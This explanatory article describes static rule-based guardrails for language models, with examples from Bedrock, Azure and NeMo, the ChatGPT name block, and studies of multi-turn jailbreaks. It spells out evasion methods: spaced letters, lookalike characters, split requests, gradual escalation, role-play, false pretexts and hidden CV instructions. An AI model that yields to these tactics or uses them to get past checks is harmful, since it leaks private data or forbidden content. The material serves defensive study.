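# Static rule-based guardrails for language models, and why multi-turn attacks get past them

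## What is a static rule-based guardrail, and what else guards a language model?

A guardrail is a check outside a language model that can block, alter or log what goes into the model or what comes out of it. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. The simplest guardrails are rules that people write by hand, such as a list of forbidden words, a text pattern that matches phone numbers, or a limit on message length. In a static rule-based guardrail, those rules stay the same while the system runs. A shop might use one to stop its chatbot from mentioning a competitor by name.

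Static rules take little compute to run and are easy to inspect, but they have a well-known weakness. A person can spread a request over several messages, none of which matches a rule. This may be because hand-written rules are too crude to recognise such a request, or because the guardrail checks only one message at a time. In the second case, a more sophisticated guardrail with the same limit would also fail.

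### The path of one message

Suppose a bank's chat assistant runs on Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out language models. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes what happens when a customer sends the assistant a question. The guardrail first checks the message against every policy that the bank's developers have switched on, running the checks in parallel to save time. The policies may include a word list, a list of forbidden topics, filters for harmful content and a filter for personal data. If the message violates any of them, the customer gets a canned message instead of an answer from the model. Otherwise the model writes a reply, and the guardrail checks that too. It can pass the reply on unchanged, replace it with the canned message, or mask sensitive details, for example by replacing an e-mail address with a tag. AWS's *Options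 for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* also describes a "detect" setting, in which the guardrail only records what it finds, so that developers can test it before they rely on it.

An input check cannot determine from the question "What is the address?" whether the answer will contain the address of a branch or of a private person. An output check can examine the answer, but only after the model has generated it, which takes time and money. On AWS, a developer pays nothing for the model when the guardrail stops a prompt, but pays for the model and both checks when it stops a reply.

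Some systems run the input check while the model is already working. OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the introduction to the company's guardrail library, describes a "preflight" stage before the model starts, an input stage alongside it and an output stage after it. Running the check alongside the model shortens the wait but means discarding some work. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends finishing the check first where starting the model would be too expensive or risky. By default, if a guardrail in the library crashes, for instance because of a mistyped model name, the message goes through as though it had passed the check. Developers have to switch on a strict mode to get an error.

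Modern assistants do much of their work outside the chat window. To look up an order, fetch a web page or send an e-mail, the model may call a tool, a separate piece of software that returns a result. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, a Bedrock guardrail evaluates prompts, replies and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), but not tool results, tool definitions or the arguments that the model sends to a tool. OpenAI's kit for building agents has separate tool guardrails, which run only on the tools a developer attaches them to. When several agents work in a chain, the kit's input guardrails run only for the first agent, and its output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. For actions such as cancelling an order, OpenAI suggests pausing until a person approves.

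### The model's own refusals

A model can also decline a request without a guardrail. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, whereas adding a guardrail leaves the weights unchanged. The two kinds of refusal can look identical to the user. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey that classifies and tests published guardrails, gives "Sorry, I cannot assist with that" as a typical canned guardrail message, and a model might well write the same sentence on its own.

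The survey defines an attack as successful only if the guardrail allows the text and the model produces harmful content, so an attacker has to get past both.

A model may also have several guardrails with different owners. *Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of controls that act while a model is in use, lists classifiers that Anthropic runs on its own servers and that may cut off a reply. It also lists the guardrails in OpenAI's agent kit, for which OpenAI supplies the scaffolding and the application's developer supplies the rules. When a tester gets no answer, it is often hard to tell from outside whether the model, the provider or the application is responsible.

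### Rules, classifiers and judges

In their survey, Wang and colleagues sort guardrails by technique into rule-based, "model-based" and "LLM-based" ones (LLM stands for large language model). A rule-based guardrail uses keywords, simple rules of thumb and regular expressions, which describe text patterns such as "three digits, a hyphen, four digits". The rule's author can identify the exact characters that triggered it. One of the survey's examples is a detector that finds phone numbers and e-mail addresses using such rules.

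A learned classifier relies on patterns learned from examples rather than written by hand. People label each example as allowed or not allowed, and training adjusts a model until its scores agree with the labels. The classifier then scores new text, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, works this way, as do two older services, OpenAI's moderation service and Google's Perspective API. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the older services recognise only a fixed set of categories and were never meant for long, complicated conversations. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) argues that classifiers in general are limited by their categories and labelled examples, which leaves gaps in subtle harms and in languages other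 than English.

The survey's middle group also includes statistical tests, among them the perplexity filter, which fits the group awkwardly. The filter uses a language model to measure how improbable a text is and blocks anything above a threshold, which catches the strings of gibberish that some automated attacks add to a request. Because it needs no labelled examples of attacks and a person chooses the threshold, it could equally be called a hand-written rule that uses a language model to take a measurement.

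There are two ways to use a language model as the judge. The first is to train an existing model further on labelled examples, which produces a guard model. The best known is Llama Guard, which Meta made from its Llama 2 model. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists several others, including WildGuard, built from a model by the French company Mistral, and Google's ShieldGemma, whose versions run from 2 to 27 billion parameters (a parameter is one of the numbers that make up the weights). The second way is to give a general-purpose model written instructions and ask it for a verdict. The check in OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* sends the text to a model such as GPT-4.1 mini, which returns a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. The check intervenes if the confidence reaches a threshold the developer sets, 0.7 in the sample configuration. People write the policy, but the model's ability to apply it to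 a new sentence comes from training, so the check counts as a learned guardrail.

Products combine all of these. OpenAI ships one library that contains a filter with lists of allowed and blocked web addresses, a moderation classifier and the jailbreak judge, and it calls each of them a guardrail.

### What "static" means

A static guardrail cannot adjust its own patterns, lists or thresholds in response to the conversation in progress, although a developer can still edit them. Most learned classifiers are also fixed between rounds of training, so the word "static" alone does not distinguish rules from classifiers. Rules differ in that people write the criteria instead of producing them through training. Hosted classifiers can also change without any action by the developer. AWS periodically and automatically updates the models behind Bedrock's filters and advises customers to keep testing,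 so a message that passes one month could fail the next.

Wang and colleagues use "static" differently, which can mislead anyone who consults their survey for evidence about rules. They call a defence static if it analyses the input without modifying it, and dynamic if it alters the input. Llama Guard is therefore static even though it is a learned model, as is nearly every other defence that the survey marks as static. SmoothLLM counts as dynamic because it makes several copies of a prompt and scrambles some of the characters in each, even though it then checks the replies against a keyword list that never changes.

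### Two differences that people often confuse

A guardrail's criterion is one matter and the amount of text it works on is another. Call one user message together with the model's reply a turn. A per-message check decides from the current message or reply only; a conversation-level check also uses earlier turns. Combined with the difference between written and learned criteria, this gives four possibilities:

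| | One message | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules that people write** | A pattern that finds card numbers in the latest message | A rule that ends the chat after three questions about another customer's account |
| **Learned from examples** | A classifier that scores the latest message | A language model that scores the last ten turns together |

A single setting can determine whether a guardrail checks one message or several. OpenAI's jailbreak check includes up to ten turns by default, but a developer who sets the maximum to one gets a per-message check using the same model. AWS lets developers send the guardrail only the user's input, without the conversation history. Strands Agents, a software kit for building AI agents, has an option, off by default, to evaluate only the latest user message, which cuts costs in long conversations. Developers trying to save money may therefore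 limit even a capable guard model to a single message.

The same thing happened by accident in Drupal, a system for building websites. In the bug report *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, abhisekmazumdar explains that Drupal's regular-expression guardrail and its topic guardrail both receive the full chat but check only the final message. The report's example is a first message that a rule would normally catch, followed by a harmless one. A guardrail that was running during the first turn would have caught the first message then. A conversation in which no message breaks a rule by itself is harder to catch.

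The confusion arises because guardrails that differ in method often also differ in how much text they check. If a guard model that reads the whole conversation catches more than a keyword list that checks single messages, the longer text might be the entire reason, so the result does not show that rules are obsolete. A fair test would change only the method or only the amount of text, but few published comparisons do this. Labels can also mislead. Wang and colleagues define "session-level" guardrails as ones that consider the entire conversation history, but in their experiments they use the term for guard models that receive the user's input together with the model's output, which may be only one turn.

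### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Imagine a guardrail that checks 1,000 incoming messages, of which 100 are attacks and 900 are harmless.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Suppose a guardrail checks 100 attacks and 900 harmless messages, and flags 60 of the attacks and 45 of the harmless messages. Its recall, the share of attacks it flags, is 60%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless messages it flags, is 5%. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are attacks, is 60 out of 105, or about 57%. If a guardrail uses a score, a stricter threshold normally raises both recall and the false positive rate.

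Precision depends on how common attacks are. If the same guardrail checked 100 attacks and 90,000 harmless messages, it would raise 4,500 false alarms and its precision would fall to about 1.3%. On a test set that is half attacks, its precision would be 92%. OpenAI tested its jailbreak check on 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks, so the precision figures from that test would not apply to a service where attacks are rare.

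None of these numbers gives the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that end in harmful output despite all the safeguards in place. Suppose the model refuses 30 of the 40 attacks that the guardrail missed. Ten attacks succeed, and the attack success rate is 10%. For a system with a check on inputs only, the relation is

attack success rate = (1 − recall) × (share of missed attacks that the model complies with)

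or, in the example, 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10.

The attack success rate can be low even when the guardrail misses most harmful requests, because the model may refuse them itself. Wang and colleagues sent 315 harmful requests in Bengali to Meta's Llama 3, with Llama Guard checking the inputs. Llama Guard let 95.2% of them through, a recall of under 5%, yet only 4.4% of the 315 requests succeeded. The success rate was also 4.4% with no guardrail, so the model would apparently have refused the fifteen or so requests that Llama Guard caught.

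Two details of the survey's method affect how its numbers can be compared. GPT-4o graded each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack, so a looser standard would have produced the same or higher success rates. The survey also reports a "pass guardrail rate", which for a check on inputs is 1 minus recall. For guard models placed on outputs, this rate equals the attack success rate for every attack tested, which makes sense only if the language model's refusals do not count as passes. The rate therefore cannot be used to rank the input and output versions of the same guard model.

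### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes a model produce what its safeguards should prevent. The attacker is normally the user, and the harm is in what the model writes. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. For example, a job applicant might hide an instruction in white text in a CV to make the employer's screening model give it a high mark. The user here is the employer, who has done nothing wrong, and a filter for harmful content would not flag the favourable assessment. Jailbreaks and prompt injection can overlap, because an injected instruction may ask for forbidden content.

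Products differ in where they draw the line between jailbreaks and prompt injection. OpenAI's jailbreak check also looks for prompt injection. OpenAI says the check targets attempts at manipulation rather than harmful content as such, so it may not cover a blunt request for something forbidden. The separate check in OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* examines tool calls and their results, and tests whether each call fits what the user asked for. On Bedrock, a CV that arrived as a tool result would bypass the guardrail, because AWS doesn't evaluate tool results. Success against one kind of attack is a poor guide to success against the other. When Wang and colleagues tested guardrails based on language models against 203 prompt injection samples, they judged the filtering "modest at best".

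## How does a rule-based guardrail decide?

A rule-based guardrail usually cleans up the text, searches it for matches, and then blocks, edits or records what it finds. Some guardrails give each rule a weight and act only when the total weight of the matching rules reaches a threshold.

Suppose a company has an assistant that answers employees' questions about holidays, office hours and colleagues' contact details. Its developer writes three rules:

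1. Replace any US social security number, in a message or a reply, with the tag "[ID NUMBER]".
2. Block any message that contains the word "disciplinary", "grievance" or "bonus", and refer the employee to the personnel department.
3. Block any reply in which the name of a member of staff appears within 60 characters of a dollar amount.

### Cleaning up the text

Computers store capital and small letters as different numbers, so a strict search for "bonus" would miss "Bonus". Many filters therefore ignore case, though the default varies. In NVIDIA's open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails, patterns are case-sensitive unless the developer changes a setting, according to *Regular Expression Detection Integration*. The filter described in TrueFoundry's *Word Filtering* ignores case by default. *Denied words*, a help page for the Ingenious chatbot platform, describes a filter that ignores punctuation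 as well, so "crypto!" counts as "crypto".

Spacing causes similar trouble. If a line break falls between "Maria" and "Lopez", a search for the full name fails unless the guardrail first turns line breaks and double spaces into single spaces. Someone may type a word with a space after every letter. Deleting all the spaces would restore the word, but the guardrail would then have to search inside one long string, where "low-carbon US office" becomes "low-carbonusoffice" and contains "bonus".

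Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, contains many lookalikes. The Cyrillic "о" looks the same as the Latin "o" on most screens, but they are different characters, so a word spelled with the Cyrillic one won't match its entry in a word list. Unicode defines normalisation, a conversion that turns some variants, such as the extra-wide letters of East Asian typesetting, into ordinary characters. It leaves Cyrillic letters unchanged, so a developer who wants to catch them needs a separate table of lookalikes. Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, describes Parapet, a firewall for language models that normalises each message before any other check runs. He points out that spaced-out letters and substituted characters destroy the word boundaries that word-based methods depend on.

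### Matching words and patterns

With a word list, the guardrail searches the text for each entry. The developer has to decide whether an entry can match part of a longer word. Allowing this makes "raise" match "praise", but matching only whole words makes "bonus" miss "bonuses".

A regular expression describes the form of a piece of text instead of its exact characters. The assistant's rule for identity numbers uses this one:

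`\b\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4}\b`

Read from left to right, it means:

- `\b`: the edge of a word or number
- `\d{3}`: three digits
- `-`: a hyphen
- `\d{2}`: two digits
- `-`: another hyphen
- `\d{4}`: four digits
- `\b`: another edge

The expression matches "123-45-6789" but not "123456789", which has no hyphens. NVIDIA gives a version without the two edge checks, which would also match the middle of the part number "9123-45-67890".

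Square brackets list alternatives for a single character, and a question mark makes the preceding item optional. NVIDIA's example `api[_-]?key` matches "apikey", "api-key" and "api_key", but not "api key" with a space. The expression `b[i1][a@][s\$]`, from a Microsoft guide, has two options in each pair of brackets, so it matches eight spellings of "bias", including "b1a$". However, "b!as" would get through because the first pair of brackets doesn't include an exclamation mark.

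The salary rule needs a longer expression. For an employee named Maria Lopez, it could be:

`Maria Lopez.{0,60}\$\d{2,3},\d{3}`

A dot stands for any character, so `.{0,60}` allows up to 60 characters between the name and the amount. The rest matches a dollar sign, two or three digits, a comma and three more digits. A second expression covers replies that give the amount before the name. The rule can check only whether the name and the amount appear close together, so it would also block the reply "Maria Lopez approved the $12,000 printer order."

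### Weights and thresholds

In the assistant, a single match triggers a rule. This is too strict for only slightly suspicious phrases, such as "remember this for later", which appears in many ordinary conversations. A developer can give each such phrase a weight and add up the weights.

Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, sorts suspicious phrases into categories and calculates a score for each message:

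message score = min(1, sum of the weights of the categories that match)

Phrases that tell the model to take on a different role have a weight of 0.5, and phrases that plant an instruction for later have a weight of 0.4. Claims of special permission and attempts to probe the model's limits have weights of 0.3 each. A fifth category, repetition across several messages, has a weight of 0.2. Corll uses a threshold of 0.7. If a guardrail applied that threshold to single messages, a message that combined a change of role with a claim of permission would score 0.8 and be blocked. Probing combined with a claim of permission would score only 0.6, and no category could reach the threshold alone. Corll's own system decides using a further score for the whole conversation.

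Corll chose the threshold by testing values on labelled conversations, so his guardrail is partly fitted to data, as a learned classifier is, even though a person wrote its patterns. Weights do not remove all false alarms. Corll's come from role-play, creative writing and ordinary discussions of what AI systems can do, and he attributes them to overly broad patterns.

### Blocking, redacting and logging

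The developer's settings determine what happens after a rule matches. When a NeMo pattern matches a message or a reply, the toolkit returns "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that", stops processing and logs the pattern. A guardrail can instead mask the matched part, or only log the match and let the text through.

NeMo can also apply patterns to documents. Many assistants search a collection of documents and give the model the most relevant passages. If a passage matches a forbidden pattern, NeMo removes it and the model answers from the remaining passages.

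### Four messages to the assistant

The table shows what the three rules do with four messages.

| Message | What matches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "My ID number is 123-45-6789. Is my record up to date?" | The identity number | The model receives "[ID NUMBER]" in place of the digits |
| "What does Maria Lopez earn?" | Nothing in the question, but the model replies "Maria Lopez earns $84,000" | The guardrail blocks the reply |
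| "Where can I find the disciplinary policy?" | "disciplinary" | The guardrail blocks the message, a false alarm |
| "My ID number is 123 45 6789. Is my record up to date?" | Nothing | The number reaches the model, a miss |

The developer could fix the miss by also allowing a space or no separator where the expression now requires a hyphen. The new expression, `\b\d{3}[- ]?\d{2}[- ]?\d{4}\b`, would also match any nine-digit number, including the order number 204518837. The guardrail would miss fewer identity numbers but raise more false alarms.

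The developer could fix the false alarm by making an exception for the phrase "disciplinary policy". But then the question "How did you apply the disciplinary policy to Maria Lopez?" would also pass, even though it asks for the kind of information the word list was meant to protect.

The salary rule worked because the model wrote the amount in digits. It would have missed "eighty-four thousand dollars", or a name and an amount that came in separate replies.

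### Word and pattern filters in Bedrock and Azure

Amazon's Bedrock offers both kinds of matching. According to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, a developer can list up to 10,000 words or phrases of up to three words each, and Bedrock looks for exact matches in prompts and replies. AWS also supplies a list of swear words, which it updates continually. For each entry, the developer chooses whether Bedrock blocks the text or only reports the match, and can choose differently for prompts and replies.

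Regular expressions are part of a different Bedrock filter, described in AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*. It has a learned detector for personally identifiable information (PII), to which developers can add expressions of up to 500 characters, for instance to match booking numbers. AWS advises developers to give the detector plenty of surrounding text, because a string of digits may be a user ID in one sentence and an encryption key in another. A regular expression uses such context only if its author writes it into the pattern. AWS also doesn't allow "lookaround", a feature that makes a match depend on neighbouring text without including that text in the match. A developer who wants to mask a number only when the word "booking" precedes it would therefore have to mask the word as well.

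Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation service, offers word lists to supplement its learned classifiers, which Microsoft considers sufficient for most needs. These lists, called blocklists, can hold 10,000 terms in total, each up to 128 characters long. A developer can mark an entry as a regular expression. When an entry matches, the service can either stop there or go on to run the classifiers. If it runs them, the result contains both the matching entry and a severity score for each category of harm.

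A blocklist can flag a word regardless of why it is used. In Microsoft's sample code, the list contains "price" and "offer", and the service reports a match on "price" in the test sentence "You can order a copy now for the low price of $19.99." That is useful if the developer wants to keep advertisements out of a forum, but the same entry would flag a customer's question about whether the price includes delivery.

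Developers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud can also attach blocklists to them. Each entry can be up to 1,000 characters long. According to Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI*, the developer specifies whether an entry is an exact term or a regular expression.

### NeMo Guardrails and its scripted dialogues

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit can run simple patterns like those in Bedrock and Azure. Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) uses a rule it calls "trivial" as a first exercise. The rule matches one stock phrase telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions. It ignores case, but a user who words the instruction differently will get past it.

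NeMo can do more than match patterns. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists guardrails for messages, documents, tool calls and replies, and a fifth type that controls the course of a dialogue. The developer scripts this last type in Colang, a language NVIDIA created for the purpose. A script for the staff assistant might have it refuse an employee's questions about a colleague's pay and refer the employee to the personnel department.

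To apply this rule, NeMo has to recognise that an employee is asking about pay, and it relies on a language model to do that. According to NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide*, NeMo first searches the developer's example messages for the five closest in meaning to the new one. It then puts them into a prompt with the conversation so far and asks the model to name the user's intention. In the guide's example, the model labels the question "how many unemployed people were there in March?" as "ask about headline numbers".

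NeMo then looks for a script that covers this intention. If it finds one, the script determines the next step. Otherwise, a language model chooses it. Finally, NeMo sends the user a reply that the developer wrote in advance or, if there is none, has the model write one. Even a fully scripted exchange can need a language model to work out the user's intention. In NVIDIA's tutorial *Core Colang Concepts*, the bot greets the user with a fixed reply, but interpreting "Hello!" still took one model call, which lasted 0.48 seconds.

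The model can recognise "What does Maria take home each month?" as a question about pay even though it contains none of the words a developer might have listed. But if the model mislabels it as a request for contact details, the refusal script doesn't start. Because the script depends on a learned model, a NeMo dialogue rule is only partly rule-based. The rule also uses earlier messages, unlike a pattern that checks one message at a time.

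Developers can avoid calling a language model by using only NeMo's simpler checks. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* includes a set-up that does this with regular expressions and other built-in detectors.

### Replies that appear as the model writes them

Chat assistants usually stream a reply, showing it while the model is still writing it. This complicates output rules because the guardrail has to decide about an unfinished reply. It can hold the text back until it has checked it, which makes the user wait, or show the text at once and check it afterwards.

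By default, Bedrock holds back each part of the reply until it has checked it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* also describes a faster mode, in which the user sees each part immediately while the check runs in the background. If the check finds a violation, Bedrock blocks the rest of the reply, but the user may already have read the forbidden part. Bedrock cannot mask personal data in this mode.

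NeMo does the reverse by default, sending text to the user first and checking it afterwards, although a developer can change the order. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* sets the size of each portion at 200 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. Since a forbidden phrase might begin in one portion and end in the next, NeMo includes the last 50 tokens of the previous portion in each new check. The second check therefore covers tokens 151 to 400.

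For a pattern with a maximum length, the overlap can be no more than one token shorter than the longest possible match. The assistant's salary rule matches a name and an amount with up to 60 characters between them, which is about 20 tokens of English, so an overlap of 50 tokens is enough. A rule that blocked a name and a salary anywhere in the same reply could fail, because if the name were at token 100 and the salary at token 300, no single check would include both.

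Checking text in very small pieces can split words. Bedrock applies a guardrail every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). AWS's example of the setting splits a greeting into pieces of at least three characters, and the first two are "Hel" and "lo, ". A word filter that checked each piece separately would miss "Hello".

Streaming also gives simple rules an advantage. In DefenseClaw, a security gateway from Cisco, only regular expressions check a reply while it streams to the user, because a language model would be too slow. DefenseClaw holds back roughly the first thousand characters, then checks again whenever the text has grown by at least 500. It runs its normal inspection on the complete text at the end, when the user may already have seen most of a long reply.

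### The names that ChatGPT could not write

In late 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that the chatbot could not write the name "David Mayer", probably because of a literal output rule. Cuthbertson (2024), in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*, reported for The Independent that ChatGPT responded with the error message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a collection of cases in which AI systems caused problems, ChatGPT stopped partway through its reply and the text it had already written disappeared. One would expect this from a system that shows text before checking it.

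404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reproduced the error with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. OpenAI soon fixed the error for "David Mayer", but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that several other names still triggered it.

The block seems to have depended on the exact spelling of the name. ZME Science reported that ChatGPT would discuss "David de Rothschild", whom some users suspected of being behind the block, but crashed when it wrote "David Mayer". NDTV quoted a reply in which ChatGPT wrote "d@vid m@yer" without crashing. A model that had learned to avoid a particular person would probably have reacted to these variants too. The block also affected everyone called David Mayer, since a list of names doesn't distinguish between people who share a name.

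OpenAI said that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name" and that the tool kept it out of replies, but did not explain the mechanism in detail. A second report in the AI Incident Database mentions a "block list", but the company's quoted statement does not. 404 Media found that a prompt containing the name was enough to end the chat. This could mean that inputs were also checked, or that ChatGPT repeated the name in its reply and set off the output check. When users asked ChatGPT, it offered an explanation about sensitive names, but this is weak evidence because a language model normally has no access to the guardrails around it.

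### What fixed rules guarantee

An unchanged pattern or word list always produces the same result for the same text. The staff assistant's developer can therefore run the four test messages again after every change and know that any difference in the results comes from that change. The developer also knows that the identity-number rule will match every number written in the format 123-45-6789, whatever else the message contains, including arguments or instructions to let the number through.

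A rule-based guardrail is guaranteed to give the same result only as long as its rules and the text it receives stay the same. AWS can add a word to its list of swear words overnight. On Azure, a change to a blocklist can take about five minutes to take effect, so two identical messages may get different results during that time. In a streamed reply, the result can depend on where the system divides the text.

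Some learned classifiers are just as consistent as rules. In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Corll argues that the first check on every request should be fast, predictable and easy to inspect, and that the text it examines should not be able to give it instructions. He uses a small learned classifier for that check and applies hand-written patterns later. His argument counts against using a general-purpose language model as the first check, but it does not favour rules over every kind of classifier.

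A rule's decisions are also easy to explain, because the guardrail can report exactly what matched. AWS's *GuardrailCustomWord* specifies that, for a word filter, Bedrock returns the matched word and the action it took. For a regular expression, AWS's *GuardrailRegexFilter* also includes the rule's name and the expression itself. If an employee complains that the assistant won't say where the disciplinary policy is, the developer can look up the match and see which word caused the problem. Someone still has to read the message to judge whether it was harmful.

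These records can expose private data. AWS warns that when Bedrock masks a personal detail, its report to the application still contains the original. If the developer has turned on request logging, the log also contains the full, unmasked message. An identity number that the guardrail hides from the model may therefore remain readable in the company's files.

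## What is a multi-turn attack, and how often does it succeed?

A multi-turn attack is an attempt to obtain forbidden content or behaviour through a series of connected messages. Such attacks are possible because a chatbot takes the whole conversation into account when it writes a reply. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, express this as

r<sub>t</sub> = M(q<sub>t</sub> | H<sub>t−1</sub>)

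where q<sub>t</sub> is the user's message in turn t, M is the model, r<sub>t</sub> is its reply, and H<sub>t−1</sub> contains all earlier messages and replies. An attacker can use the early turns to supply background or to get the model to accept an assumption, and make the harmful aim clear only near the end. Most of the messages and replies may be harmless. Some attacks follow a plan written in advance, while in others the attacker writes each message after reading the last reply.

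### The general forms

Suppose an employee wants the staff assistant to reveal what Maria Lopez earns. He could split the task into parts, asking for her pay grade, her years of service and the company's pay table in separate messages, and then work out the salary himself. He could escalate gradually, asking first how the company sets salaries, then about her department and finally about her. He could build a misleading context by claiming to be checking the payroll for errors, or by asking the assistant to play a payroll clerk in a story. Or he could reword his question after each refusal, perhaps asking for a range instead of an exact figure. He could combine these approaches, and no single message would have to match a rule.

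### Cisco's test of 15 models

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026), two Cisco researchers, compared single prompts with multi-turn attacks. They tested 15 closed models (models whose developers do not release the weights) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They gave each model the same 2,006 single prompts, 30,090 in all, and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations.

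Single prompts succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, depending on the model, while multi-turn attacks succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time. The table shows eight of the results. The single-prompt rate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from SC Media, and the single-prompt rates for Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite are calculated from the differences that Conley and Chang report.

| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
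|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

GPT-5.4 looks about as safe as Claude Opus 4.6 on single prompts but does clearly worse over several turns. Amazon's three Nova models showed the opposite pattern. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all 15 models, although about a third of single-prompt attacks succeeded against it. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, roughly halved its multi-turn rate.

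Conley and Chang describe their study as comparative, not causal, and do not explain why the Nova models differ from the rest. They compared each model's results on the two tests but did not match the requests, so the difference between a model's two rates may partly reflect different prompts. A model could do badly on the single prompts because of their content or wording, which would make its multi-turn rate look good by comparison.

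Chance is unlikely to explain the large changes. The researchers made about 466 multi-turn attacks per model and estimate the margin of error as 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of attacks. For a rate near 25%, the margin is about four percentage points. The difference between GPT-5.4 (24.68%) and GPT-5.2 (23.50%) could therefore be due to chance, but GPT-5.4's rise from 2.74% is unlikely to be. The real margin is probably wider, because an average conversation contained 4.8 attacks and attacks in the same conversation are unlikely to be independent. Because conversations often contained several attacks, the share with at least one successful attack could also be higher than the published rates.

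Success depended much more on the model than on the form of attack. The average success rate across all models ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play. Within each form, the rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points. These rates don't estimate how often attacks succeed in everyday use, because Cisco deliberately included prompts known to work well.

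The study tested the models without content filters or other outside guardrails, so its rates measure only the models' own resistance. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang says that guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it". SC Media quotes Cisco's conclusion that protection has to move outside the model. Cisco stands to profit from this conclusion because it sells guardrails, and slides by Cisco (2026) describe another guardrail it is building for AI agents. The study gives good reason to want extra protection but does not measure how much a guardrail would add.

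Cisco's rates may not hold for models released since May 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. According to Help Net Security, Cisco had earlier found the same pattern in eight open models, whose weights anyone can download. Multi-turn attacks on those models succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts.

### Human attackers in 2024

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced testers to attack four versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had modified to resist jailbreaks. The testers used an ordinary chat window and tried to make the models carry out 240 harmful tasks from HarmBench, a standard test collection. Up to three people could attempt each task independently, with 30 minutes each. Human reviewers and a language model then checked the apparent successes.

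Human testers succeeded on 70.4% of the tasks against a defence called CYGNET, whose developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks. On the other three versions, the testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks, even though the automated attacks got credit for a task if any one of the six succeeded.

These results show that low scores against automated attacks did not guarantee safety against people, but not how much of the difference came from using several turns. People may write more convincing messages than programs, the testers had half an hour, and sometimes a second or third person made a fresh attempt. Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the rates. About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn, but the testers could use as many as they liked, so some of those attacks might also have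 worked in one. The models were tested without guard models or perplexity filters.

### Better attacks or more tries?

A long conversation gives an attacker more chances to succeed. If every try has the same probability of success, p, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>K</sup>

If each try has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. That is almost thirteen times the chance for one try, even though no single try has become more effective. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to show that a 1% chance grows to about 60% over 90 tries.

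This arithmetic could account for much of the increase in Cisco's figures. At GPT-5.4's single-prompt rate, at least one of ten independent tries would succeed about 24% of the time, which is close to the model's multi-turn rate. Claude Opus 4.6 would need about five tries to reach its multi-turn rate, and Gemini 3 Pro about seven. Cisco did not run this experiment, so the match does not establish the cause, but a large increase need not mean that conversation itself weakens a model. The formula cannot explain the Nova results, because extra tries never reduce the chance of at least one success.

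The formula also assumes that every try has the same, independent chance of success. If 5% of requests always succeed and the other 95% never do, the average rate is still 5%, but trying each request 20 times brings no gain. Real requests vary in difficulty, so repetition usually helps less than the formula predicts from the average rate.

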